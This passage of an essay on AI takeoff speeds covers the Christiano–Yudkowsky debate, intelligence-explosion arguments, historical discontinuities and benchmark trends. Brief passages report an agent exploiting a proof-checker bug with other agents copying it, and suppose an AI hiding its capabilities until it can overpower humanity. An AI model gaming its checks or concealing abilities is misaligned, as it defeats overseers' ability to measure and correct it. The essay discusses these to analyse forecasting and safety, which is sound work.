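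Some of these leaps come from how tests are scored. If a test gives no credit for a nearly right answer, a model can improve for years and still score zero. Shah and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this explanation: people often need the answer to be exactly right, and analysts tend to find the smoother measure only after the leap has surprised them.

The safety plan relies on continuity because it lets developers learn from the models they have. They can test a safeguard on today's system, extrapolate to the next few, and strengthen the sealed environments in which models run before any model can copy itself out. If a chatbot could turn in a single step into a system that made all human work obsolete, Shah and colleagues think they would very probably have overlooked some major problem. Developers would have to protect every model against every imaginable ability, which would be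 impractical for any company.

Shah and colleagues don't assume that progress will be steady over calendar time, so they propose using AI to speed up safety work too if progress suddenly accelerates. Progress would then still look gradual relative to the thought put into preparing for it. This works only if safety research gets its share of the added AI labour. If AI made capability research ten times as fast and safety research twice as fast, safety researchers would face five times as much change as before for each unit of work they completed.

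### When the weaker systems stay out of sight

Christiano's investor earns six months of profit by selling the weaker system, but a laboratory might prefer not to sell it. Chips used to answer customers' questions can't run experiments at the same time, and if the laboratory's best model is speeding up its own research, a six-month lead could be worth more than the lost revenue. Davidson raises this possibility in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The weaker versions would still come first, as Christiano says, but only the laboratory's staff would see them. Once self-improvement slowed down, the laboratory would have good reason to sell, and its customers might get several generations of progress in one release.

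Davidson doubts that laboratories would hold back everything. They need income and new investors, and as long as they do, they would probably still sell whatever was easiest to sell. Other companies could specialise in serving the market. But a laboratory could hide the fastest part of the transition by keeping back only its last few models.

Regulation can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Yudkowsky's example is flawless machine translation, which could exist for years without opening the world's labour markets because rules would still restrict hiring across borders. Davidson expects regulation to constrain AI research less than the rest of the economy. If so, it would delay the intermediate products much more than the systems that come after them.

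Christiano conceded a version of this point to Yudkowsky. He thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day change their minds. Davidson estimated a 15% or so chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when a system could first overpower humanity, and called that estimate especially unreliable. Three trillion dollars corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks. He expected a system that dangerous to be capable of more than 60% of them, which leaves room for many profitable products if someone is willing and allowed to sell them.

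## The case for an abrupt jump

Christiano expects profitable weaker systems to come before a superhuman one. People who expect an abrupt jump think the last system before the superhuman one could be so much weaker that selling it would change little and warn almost nobody. Their argument goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* recounts that Good also thought such a machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. It didn't, which doesn't refute the mechanism he described, but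 the mechanism alone isn't enough to predict a date.

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the idea of an abrupt jump online in 2008. Hanson expected a change spread over decades, like industrialisation, while Yudkowsky expected one that took between a few hours and a few years. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added the idea of a crossover, the point at which AI itself supplies much of the effort that goes into improving it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but couldn't rule out a slow one. Yudkowsky took up the argument again with Christiano in late 2021.

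*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* separates two claims that people often merge. The first is that AI capability will jump at around the human level, even without self-improvement. The second is that AI will eventually improve itself explosively. Yudkowsky holds both, while Christiano accepts the second but rejects the first.

### Apes and humans

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. A chimpanzee has about four times as many neurons as a rhesus monkey but lives in much the same way. Only the step to humans led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. Yudkowsky infers that similar increases in the size of a mind can have very different results. A laboratory that keeps enlarging its models might see a small improvement from nearly every increase and a world-changing one from a single increase of similar size.

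The change was also quick by evolutionary standards, taking about seven million of the roughly 500 million years since the Cambrian period. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander points out that the same share of the history of AI research is about one year, though he calls the comparison very forced. If the comparison held, there would be no time for the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano expects.

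Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that evolution didn't need ten times as long for each further improvement in our ancestors' brains. He concludes that intelligence probably doesn't become much harder to improve just above the human level.

Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has no sales department, and whose sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight when it finally opens one. AI companies are always trying to make their systems useful, and are unlikely to overlook anything so obvious. Yudkowsky grants that this should change the curve somewhat, but doubts it guarantees that a well-rounded, nearly human system will come first.

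Christiano's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. Much of the human advantage over apes also comes from accumulated knowledge, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Language models already get a large part of that knowledge from their training data, so they can't make the same leap again. The comparison with apes still shows that a small change in design can have enormous effects, but mainly where nobody was working towards those effects.

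### One missing part

Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence may be like a watch, which doesn't tell the time at all if one gear is missing. He argues that the Wright brothers succeeded by building the first aeroplane that could fly, not by giving an earlier failure four times the wingspan. He also points out that, a year before Bitcoin, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

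The size of the last step depends partly on how many breakthroughs remain. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* argues that if AI needs only a few more, each one covers a large part of the remaining distance, whereas if it needs dozens, the last will be a modest improvement on something already nearly as useful. The essay cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who named four areas that need a conceptual breakthrough, including common sense and cumulative learning.

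The main reply is that a technology can work for the first time without working well. The Wrights' first powered flight in 1903 lasted 12 seconds, and airlines didn't appear until years later. The first nuclear weapons, by contrast, could destroy a city. An AI system is more likely to be powerful from the start, as the bomb was, if its other parts are already excellent when developers add the missing one.

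That condition is becoming easier to meet. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes broad agreement that today's basic training methods won't reach human-level AI without additions. One missing ability is continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from its work after training ends. A model that is already expert in law and programming would gain far more from it than a model from 2019. But many researchers are working on continual learning, so weak versions may well reach customers before a good one exists.

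### Resources waiting for a method

An overhang is a stock of resources that people have already built but can't yet use fully. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) describes an overhang of computing power. Suppose chips keep improving while researchers struggle for years to find the right algorithm. When they find it, they can run it at once on an enormous number of cheap machines. If computing power doubled every two years and the algorithm came 20 years late, each machine could run about 1,000 copies instead of one.

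Data and tools can accumulate in the same way. On its first day, a new kind of AI could start using resources that humanity took centuries to build. It could read much of what people have written, rent computers by the hour and order custom molecules from laboratories by email.

A comment on *Superintelligence 6* objects that developers have probably already used up the overhangs in hardware and data, and that each can happen only once. This is a good objection to the 2014 version of the argument. Developers now train on as much text as they can get and buy chips as fast as they can, so no vast stock of computers sits idle.

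A more efficient algorithm would create a new overhang, however. If it did the same work with a hundredth of the computing power, every existing data centre could suddenly do a hundred times as much. Companies can also move chips from one job to another. Genewein and colleagues think a company with AI systems that do research could run 20 times as many within hours this way. They cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and training that many people takes years.

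### Self-improvement and the chain reaction

Yudkowsky explains the threshold for self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round:

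neutrons after n rounds = starting neutrons × kⁿ

Small differences in k around 1 lead to very different outcomes. After 10,000 rounds, a population of one million neutrons falls to about 45 if k = 0.999 and grows to about 22 billion if k = 1.001.

Fermi's team slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then settled. After one more pull of twelve inches, the level kept rising. With a multiplication factor of only 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes and had grown about 16,000-fold when the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

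In AI, k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky describes three outcomes. If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. If it is slightly above 1, growth resembles that of the world economy. If it is well above 1 and each round of improvement is short, the result is an explosion. He uses the reactor only to illustrate how a feedback process can behave differently once it crosses a threshold, and says he isn't arguing by analogy, because uranium isn't intelligent.

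Christiano answers that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that the mediocre stage might last only days, and that a small change near the threshold produces a large change in output. Alexander finds the comparison with neutrons confusing, because an AI keeps the improvements it makes. He also expects people to fill the gaps while AI can do only part of the research.

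A simple calculation shows what both sides get right. Suppose human researchers make 100 improvements a year, and each improvement lets AI find k more. As long as k is below 1, the total is:

total improvements = 100 / (1 − k)

The total is 200 at k = 0.5, 1,000 at k = 0.9 and 10,000 at k = 0.99. At k = 1 the formula breaks down, because the AI no longer needs the people. Christiano is right that AI would multiply the researchers' output before it could do without them, and a laboratory that measured this would have some warning. But the warning could be short, because raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the total by five, while the much smaller increase from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten.

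### How long each round takes

The growth of the reaction in the Chicago pile also depended on how quickly neutrons were released, not just on k. Uranium releases most of its neutrons immediately, but about 0.6% come later, from the breakdown of other atoms. Fermi's pile needed these late neutrons to get above k = 1, so their delay limited how fast the reaction could grow. With the same k from immediate neutrons alone, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast as it did.

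In the feedback loop of AI improvement, software can advance faster than new chip factories can be built. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that software gains could be especially rapid because they don't have to wait for manufacturing. Short rounds of improvement also compound quickly. Yudkowsky points out that an investment that grows by 0.1% an hour is far better than one that grows 100-fold in a year. If the hourly gains continued, they would multiply the investment more than 6,000-fold over the year.

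Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what this means for the most extreme forecasts. Many models of self-improvement use an equation of this form, where A is the AI's capability and c is a constant:

dA/dt = c · Aʳ

If r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite on a definite date. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in rounds. Unless those rounds keep getting shorter, fast enough and without limit, only a finite number fit into a year, so capability can rise extremely fast but never becomes infinite.

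He illustrates this with a model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. In the model, AI systems that do research double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so each further doubling takes half as long as the one before. As in Christiano's series of doublings, the total time is finite, here four years. Ord thinks each round very likely has some minimum length, because training a model takes months and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. Someone can change the software around a model within seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly unless the model changes too.

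Ord's argument is convincing against literal infinity but much weaker against an abrupt jump. If no round in Solomonoff's model could take less than a month, the process would reach that limit after nearly four years. Computer speed would then increase about 4,000-fold every year until something else limited it.

### Why today's products would give little warning

Suppose someone could measure intelligence exactly, on a scale where an average person scores 100. An AI starts at 0.1 and triples its score every year. In the fourth year it goes from 2.7 to 8.1, and a minor journal publishes a paper about it. In the seventh it goes from 73 to 219, and society changes completely. This is a version of an example from *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The AI's growth rate stays the same throughout, but the effects that matter to people arrive all at once.

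Real measures have a similar problem. Researchers can track how well language models predict text, and the scores improve fairly smoothly. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that no one can tell from a particular score which abilities come with it. Nobody could have known from the scores alone when models would become useful. Yudkowsky expects that even as the world ends, someone could look back and find smooth underlying trends.

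Christiano called this argument "totally bogus". He offered to predict jobs, revenue or any existing benchmark, and asked Yudkowsky to name anything else he cared about. That is a fair request, and gradual forecasts are easier to test. But some important abilities, such as inventing superweapons without human help, have no past record to extend, and the first clear data point might come too late.

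An AI might also hide what it can do. Alexander imagines an AI with a score of 200, which doubles every six months. It needs 800 to overpower humanity, so its best plan is to seem harmless for a year. Progress would then appear to slow in sales and public tests while the danger was growing.

The two men found it difficult to settle their disagreement with a bet, because they make similar predictions about the world before any jump. They eventually found a small difference over when AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, with Yudkowsky thinking an early win somewhat more likely. Alexander advised readers to move "a little" towards Yudkowsky's view if AI won. AI's gold-medal score in July 2025 justifies only that small shift, since rapid progress in mathematics is compatible with both views.

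### Which routes would produce a jump

Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks technology almost always progresses fairly smoothly. In *Discontinuous paths* she discusses one likely exception, brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into a computer in enough detail that it works. Engineers would in effect be stealing a finished design. She compares this to taking technology that an advanced civilisation keeps in a locked room nearby. People outside might improve their lock-picking for years without getting any of the technology, then get all of it once they open the door.

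Grace finds it odd that many people also expect a jump from AI that humans design themselves, for entirely different reasons. She asks whether this is a coincidence or the two cases have something in common. Part of the answer may be that the arguments about a missing part and an overhang also assume that the valuable things already exist and one obstacle keeps people from using them. Self-improvement doesn't fit this pattern, so it needs separate evidence.

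Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which they define as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. The table lists each route, an event that could make it abrupt, and some of the frictions they discuss.

| Route | What could make it abrupt | What could slow it down |
|---|---|---|
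| More computing power, larger models and more data | An important ability appears only above a certain size | Good training data, money, chips or energy run short |
| A new method | A missing part makes the existing parts work together | Research gets harder, and nobody can predict breakthroughs |
| Many AI agents working together | Someone finds a much better way to organise agents that already exist | Coordination is costly, and similar agents may add little to one another |
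| AI that improves AI | Each round makes the next one faster or larger | Experiments take time, and tests may not work for superhuman systems |

The routes can reinforce one another. More computing power, for instance, would let a laboratory run more agents, which could look for new methods. Governments could slow all four routes, though competition between countries might stop them.

Testing may be a particularly serious obstacle to self-improvement, because an AI that trains against a faulty test gets better at the wrong thing. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, while some protested and eventually organised a boycott. Training a new model on the resulting proofs would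 have taught it very little mathematics.

Another possible limit is that models learn mostly from ideas people have already had. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could have worked out general relativity. If AI has to discover new concepts through physical experiments, it will progress only as fast as those experiments allow. Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know which of these obstacles will matter. They suggest that when human-level AI arrives, people may face a series of large changes rather than a single step.

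### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and their co-authors published in April 2025, shows how a jump could look from outside a laboratory. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI agents mainly to speed up its own research. Early in 2027 it keeps its best model to itself. In July it sells a smaller version of a later model, and the amount of work this version can do astonishes the public. By September, while customers are still getting used to the July product, the company has a much stronger model that lets it do research about 50 times as fast as human researchers could alone.

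The scenario combines several of the arguments for a jump, but doesn't depend on any single breakthrough. The company can run hundreds of thousands of copies of a new model on chips it already has, and each model helps to build the next. Sarma and colleagues point out that even a forecast this aggressive may be consistent with a gradual takeoff, because AI could reach human level soon without making a sudden leap afterward. OpenBrain's researchers would see each model improve on the last, while its customers would buy a product that was already out of date and couldn't tell by how much.

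## Whether AI capabilities have come in jumps

Both sides of the argument about takeoff have cited the Wright brothers and the atomic bomb, but a few famous inventions can't show how often technology jumps. The research project AI Impacts tried to count such jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Researchers searched for inventions that seemed to have come out of nowhere, found a measurable record for each, and checked how far the invention departed from the earlier trend.

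AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years early it arrived, given the earlier trend. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump "large" if it came at least 100 years early, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly doesn't fit it.

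AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve had a large, robust jump, and ten events caused all of these. Because AI Impacts picked trends it already suspected of jumping, 12 in 38 is best read as an upper limit for technology in general. Large, robust jumps made up 1.4% of the new data points but accounted for 14% of all the progress.

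### The bomb, the aeroplane and the telegraph

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, compares explosives by how much TNT would do the work of one kilogram of each. Over about a thousand years that figure rose from 0.5 to 2, which is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The early atomic bombs reached about 4,500:

doublings from 2 to 4,500 = log₂(4,500 / 2) ≈ 11.1

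time at the old rate = 11.1 × 500 years ≈ 5,600 years

These figures are rounded. With fuller data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years, and at more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend. The same study found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, so whether the change looks abrupt depends on the measure. Even without counting the factories, an early bomb cost about $17,000 for each ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,000.

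The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner and roughly 350 years ahead of one of the trends. Aeroplanes had been getting faster every year, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until one had the range to cross, and then the record reflected all those gains at once. The Wrights' first machine could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed liners reached only in 1909, but it could travel only a few hundred feet.

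The telegraph cable of 1858 brought an even bigger jump, equal to about 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but only for short messages. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed within weeks, and nobody completed another working one for eight years.

The size of a jump also depends on what people expected beforehand. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It came about 400 years earlier than steady exponential growth would imply, but only 11 to 13 years earlier than the accelerating growth in warship size would.

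Several inventions changed the speed of later progress more than they advanced the record. The highest temperature at which any material was known to superconduct had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. A ceramic discovered in 1987 raised it to a level 140 years before that trend would have, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

Two of the cases involve AI. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress at once between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition made no jump that large in 2012 either, when a program called AlexNet won the field's main contest and convinced many researchers that neural networks were the way forward.

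Ten years is a very demanding standard for AI, though. If a measure of ability doubles every four months, a ten-year jump means 30 doublings at once, or a billionfold gain. An AI system could be far better than every competitor and still fall short of that. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that large jumps are unlikely by default and that the arguments for treating AI as an exception are unconvincing, though not decisively so. The survey supports that starting assumption, but it provides little evidence about jumps of one or two years, which would be enough to surprise a government.

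### Why steady improvement can look sudden

Reliability often plays the role for AI that range played for aeroplanes. The table takes the earlier example of a clerical job that one error would ruin and works it out for a task of 50 steps. The last column gives the length of task that a model would finish half the time.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Steps completed half the time |
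|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

If a model's errors fell from ten in every hundred steps to five and then to one, someone who tested it only on whole tasks would see it go from hopeless to poor to worth using. The calculation assumes that the model can't notice and repair a mistake. A model that learns to check its own work can improve even more suddenly, because many of its errors no longer make the whole task fail.

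Arithmetic was at the centre of a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) used the term for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. In three-digit addition, for example, small versions of GPT-3, an early language model, got almost no sums right, but accuracy rose sharply in the larger versions.

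Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had created most of the leaps. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent leaps occurred under two scoring rules that gave no credit for nearly right answers. When the researchers instead counted how many digits of a sum were wrong, the same models improved smoothly. They also made image-recognition models appear to leap by scoring them more harshly.

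Later work found that scoring wasn't the whole explanation. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, ranked models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction passed a certain threshold, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. Snell and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that giving small models extra training on a task could help predict a jump in larger models' performance, though only for models trained with up to about four times as much computing power.

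Schaeffer et al. were mostly right about the models, but the two weaknesses that Shah et al. acknowledge still apply. First, a bank needs exactly correct arithmetic, and second, forecasters seldom know in advance which smoother measure to watch.

### One scale for many tests

Single tests wear out quickly, because models soon score close to 100%. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Models from different years may never have taken the same test, but they can be compared through other models that took both. The calculation assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability, C, and the difficulty of the benchmark, D:

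score = σ(α · (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, a model level with it scores 50%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, points out that this method requires no assumption about how capability changes over time. It can therefore detect a sudden acceleration.

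Epoch AI has detected at least one acceleration in AI progress. The best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about eight points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers.

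Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible curves on four measures of ability by fitting each curve to earlier results and checking how well it predicted later ones. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. This modest jump followed by a steeper trend resembles the history of superconductors. However, several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at an unusual programming problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

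Progress has since been somewhat ahead of the faster trend. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, give or take a few points. A year later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, a gain of 20 points where the trend would have given 15. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the score notable but only one data point. It beat the previous record of 169 by 5 points, or about four months of progress at 15 points a year.

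### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures an AI model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take people an hour, a larger share of shorter tasks and a smaller share of longer ones. To measure this, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models.

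METR chose this measure because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing steps together than with any single step. The table above shows why horizons might grow exponentially. Halving a model's error rate makes the task it can finish half the time about twice as long. A laboratory that halved the error rate every few months would double the horizon just as often, without any breakthrough.

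AI time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 and have doubled every three to four months since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at tenfold a year, up from about threefold. The essay forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because laboratories could rapidly increase spending on reinforcement learning only while it was a small part of their budgets.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is because an error that makes every task seem twice as long doubles every horizon without changing the doubling time.

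Doublings of the time horizon also aren't all equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that, for AI, tasks that take people two minutes are hardly easier than tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, which may have made progress look faster than it was. Their horizons have since grown at least as fast in the harder range.

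METR has been running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warns against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because the test was nearly saturated and METR had only guessed how long people would need for many of the longest tasks. The top of the confidence interval is more than 12 times the bottom, or between three and four doublings, which is about a year of progress at the recent pace. A model could therefore have jumped six months ahead of the trend without METR being able to tell.

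In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In METR's report on the results, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that measuring those skills is becoming more difficult.

### From contest problems to open ones

Scores on some individual tests have risen much faster than either of these measures. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's score on the standard setup as 79%.

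Test designers choose problems that current models can't solve, so every such test starts with scores near zero. A score near zero doesn't show whether success is one improvement away or a hundred, so a rise from almost nothing to 79% in eight months isn't necessarily a jump in capability. The difference between Astra's two scores also shows that the software around a model can add 30 points without any change to the model itself.

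AI's progress in mathematics is harder to explain away, since nobody designed the field's open problems to suit AI. The Olympiad problems on which AI earned its gold-medal score in July 2025 are difficult, but they already have solutions that a gifted teenager can find in an hour or two. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) says he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test that includes research-level problems. Models reached 94% by September.

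In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, only 16 months after AI achieved a gold-medal score in a contest for school students.

The steps in between came so quickly that few outsiders had time to notice them. The October results also show that the ability was uneven. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, so it made no reported progress on roughly nine in ten.

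A nearly correct proof gets no credit, which makes mathematics an extreme case of the 50-step task. But a model can try many times, and a checker can discard the failures. A model with a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of finding at least one proof in 100 attempts. A fairly small gain in ability can therefore make a hopeless problem likely to be solved. Few jobs allow so many failures; a surgeon or a pilot, for example, can't make 100 attempts and keep the best one.

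### Claude Mythos Preview

The most disputed step came on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the model made about six months of progress in those two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which probably includes more programming and agent tasks.

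Anthropic fitted a line to its models' scores before and after a chosen date and compared the slopes. Progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the faster period began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. Moving the starting point by one model more than doubled the estimate, which shows how much the result depended on Mythos alone.

Outside analysts who converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch's public scale found Mythos roughly on trend. Anthropic had also been behind on that scale, so part of the step may have been catching up with competitors. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Todd thinks the most plausible explanation is chance or an unusually large training run. If Anthropic used several steps' worth of computing power at once, capabilities rose abruptly over time, but only by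 as much as the model's size would predict. Anthropic couldn't easily repeat such a step soon afterwards.

Later models provide a better test, because a one-off jump should leave the slope of the trend unchanged. Opus 4.7, a smaller model that Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the earlier trend. But by November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, which a single jump wouldn't explain. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. That fit depends on a guess about which of the chart's unnamed models belong to the Mythos family, and it uses few data points.

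Mythos was therefore probably both a larger model and the start of a somewhat faster trend. Even on Anthropic's index, it was only about four months ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts would not have counted that as a jump in any technology, but network defenders had to deal with those four months of extra progress all at once.

### What the measures leave out

Neither the ECI nor the time horizon measures how large a step in capability is. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to an intelligence quotient, which ranks people without establishing that every 15-point interval is the same amount of intelligence. For much the same models, the ECI rises in an almost straight line while time horizons curve steeply upwards. If an hour of time horizon always represented the same amount of ability, the step from Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus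 4.6 (about 12) would have been bigger than all previous progress in AI.

Changing the scale can turn a straight line into a curve, so nobody can tell from these charts whether progress is exponential. A change of scale cannot as easily create a sudden bend at a particular date. The bend in 2024 appears on several measures, which is some evidence that it is real. According to the essay, however, these measures could share the same flaw, because people design tests around what current models can nearly do.

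The charts also favour tasks whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning works best on those tasks, so the charts track the abilities that developers find easiest to improve. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's November tests that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

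Horizons are much shorter in everyday work too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published for their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. The comparison isn't exact, because the longer figures are extrapolated from the ECI and employees may give a model tasks that nobody could finish. But a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which is too large to dismiss as a measurement problem.

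A model could still improve abruptly at judgement or messy work. These charts would probably not show it, because they have no long record of either to compare against. They also date most models by their public release. The system that wrote OpenAI's October manuscripts was in use before any customer had access to it, and a public chart can't show how long OpenAI had had it.

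## How fast AI spreads through business and work

An AI model can outperform all others on every capability measure when it is released and still change little in most offices that year. If commercial applications generally spread that slowly, companies and governments can adapt to one advance before the next arrives. Whether they have that time depends on what counts as spread. Researchers can measure how many people have tried AI, the share of working hours in which people use it, how much customers pay for it, or how much workers produce per hour. These measures can give different results even within a single law office. Every lawyer there might have tried an AI assistant, and the bill for it might have tripled in a year, while the assistant helps with one working hour in 16 and the office completes about as many contracts per lawyer as before.

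### Many users but few hours

The incremental view relied on figures from 2024. In slides about the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan noted that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That gain would follow if AI made each hour of assisted work 25% more productive.

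Bick, Blandin and Deming, economists who regularly survey working-age Americans, found nearly the same share of users in late 2024 and estimated that people used generative AI in 1% to 5% of work hours. People had adopted generative AI at work as fast as they had adopted the personal computer, measured from each technology's first mass-market product.

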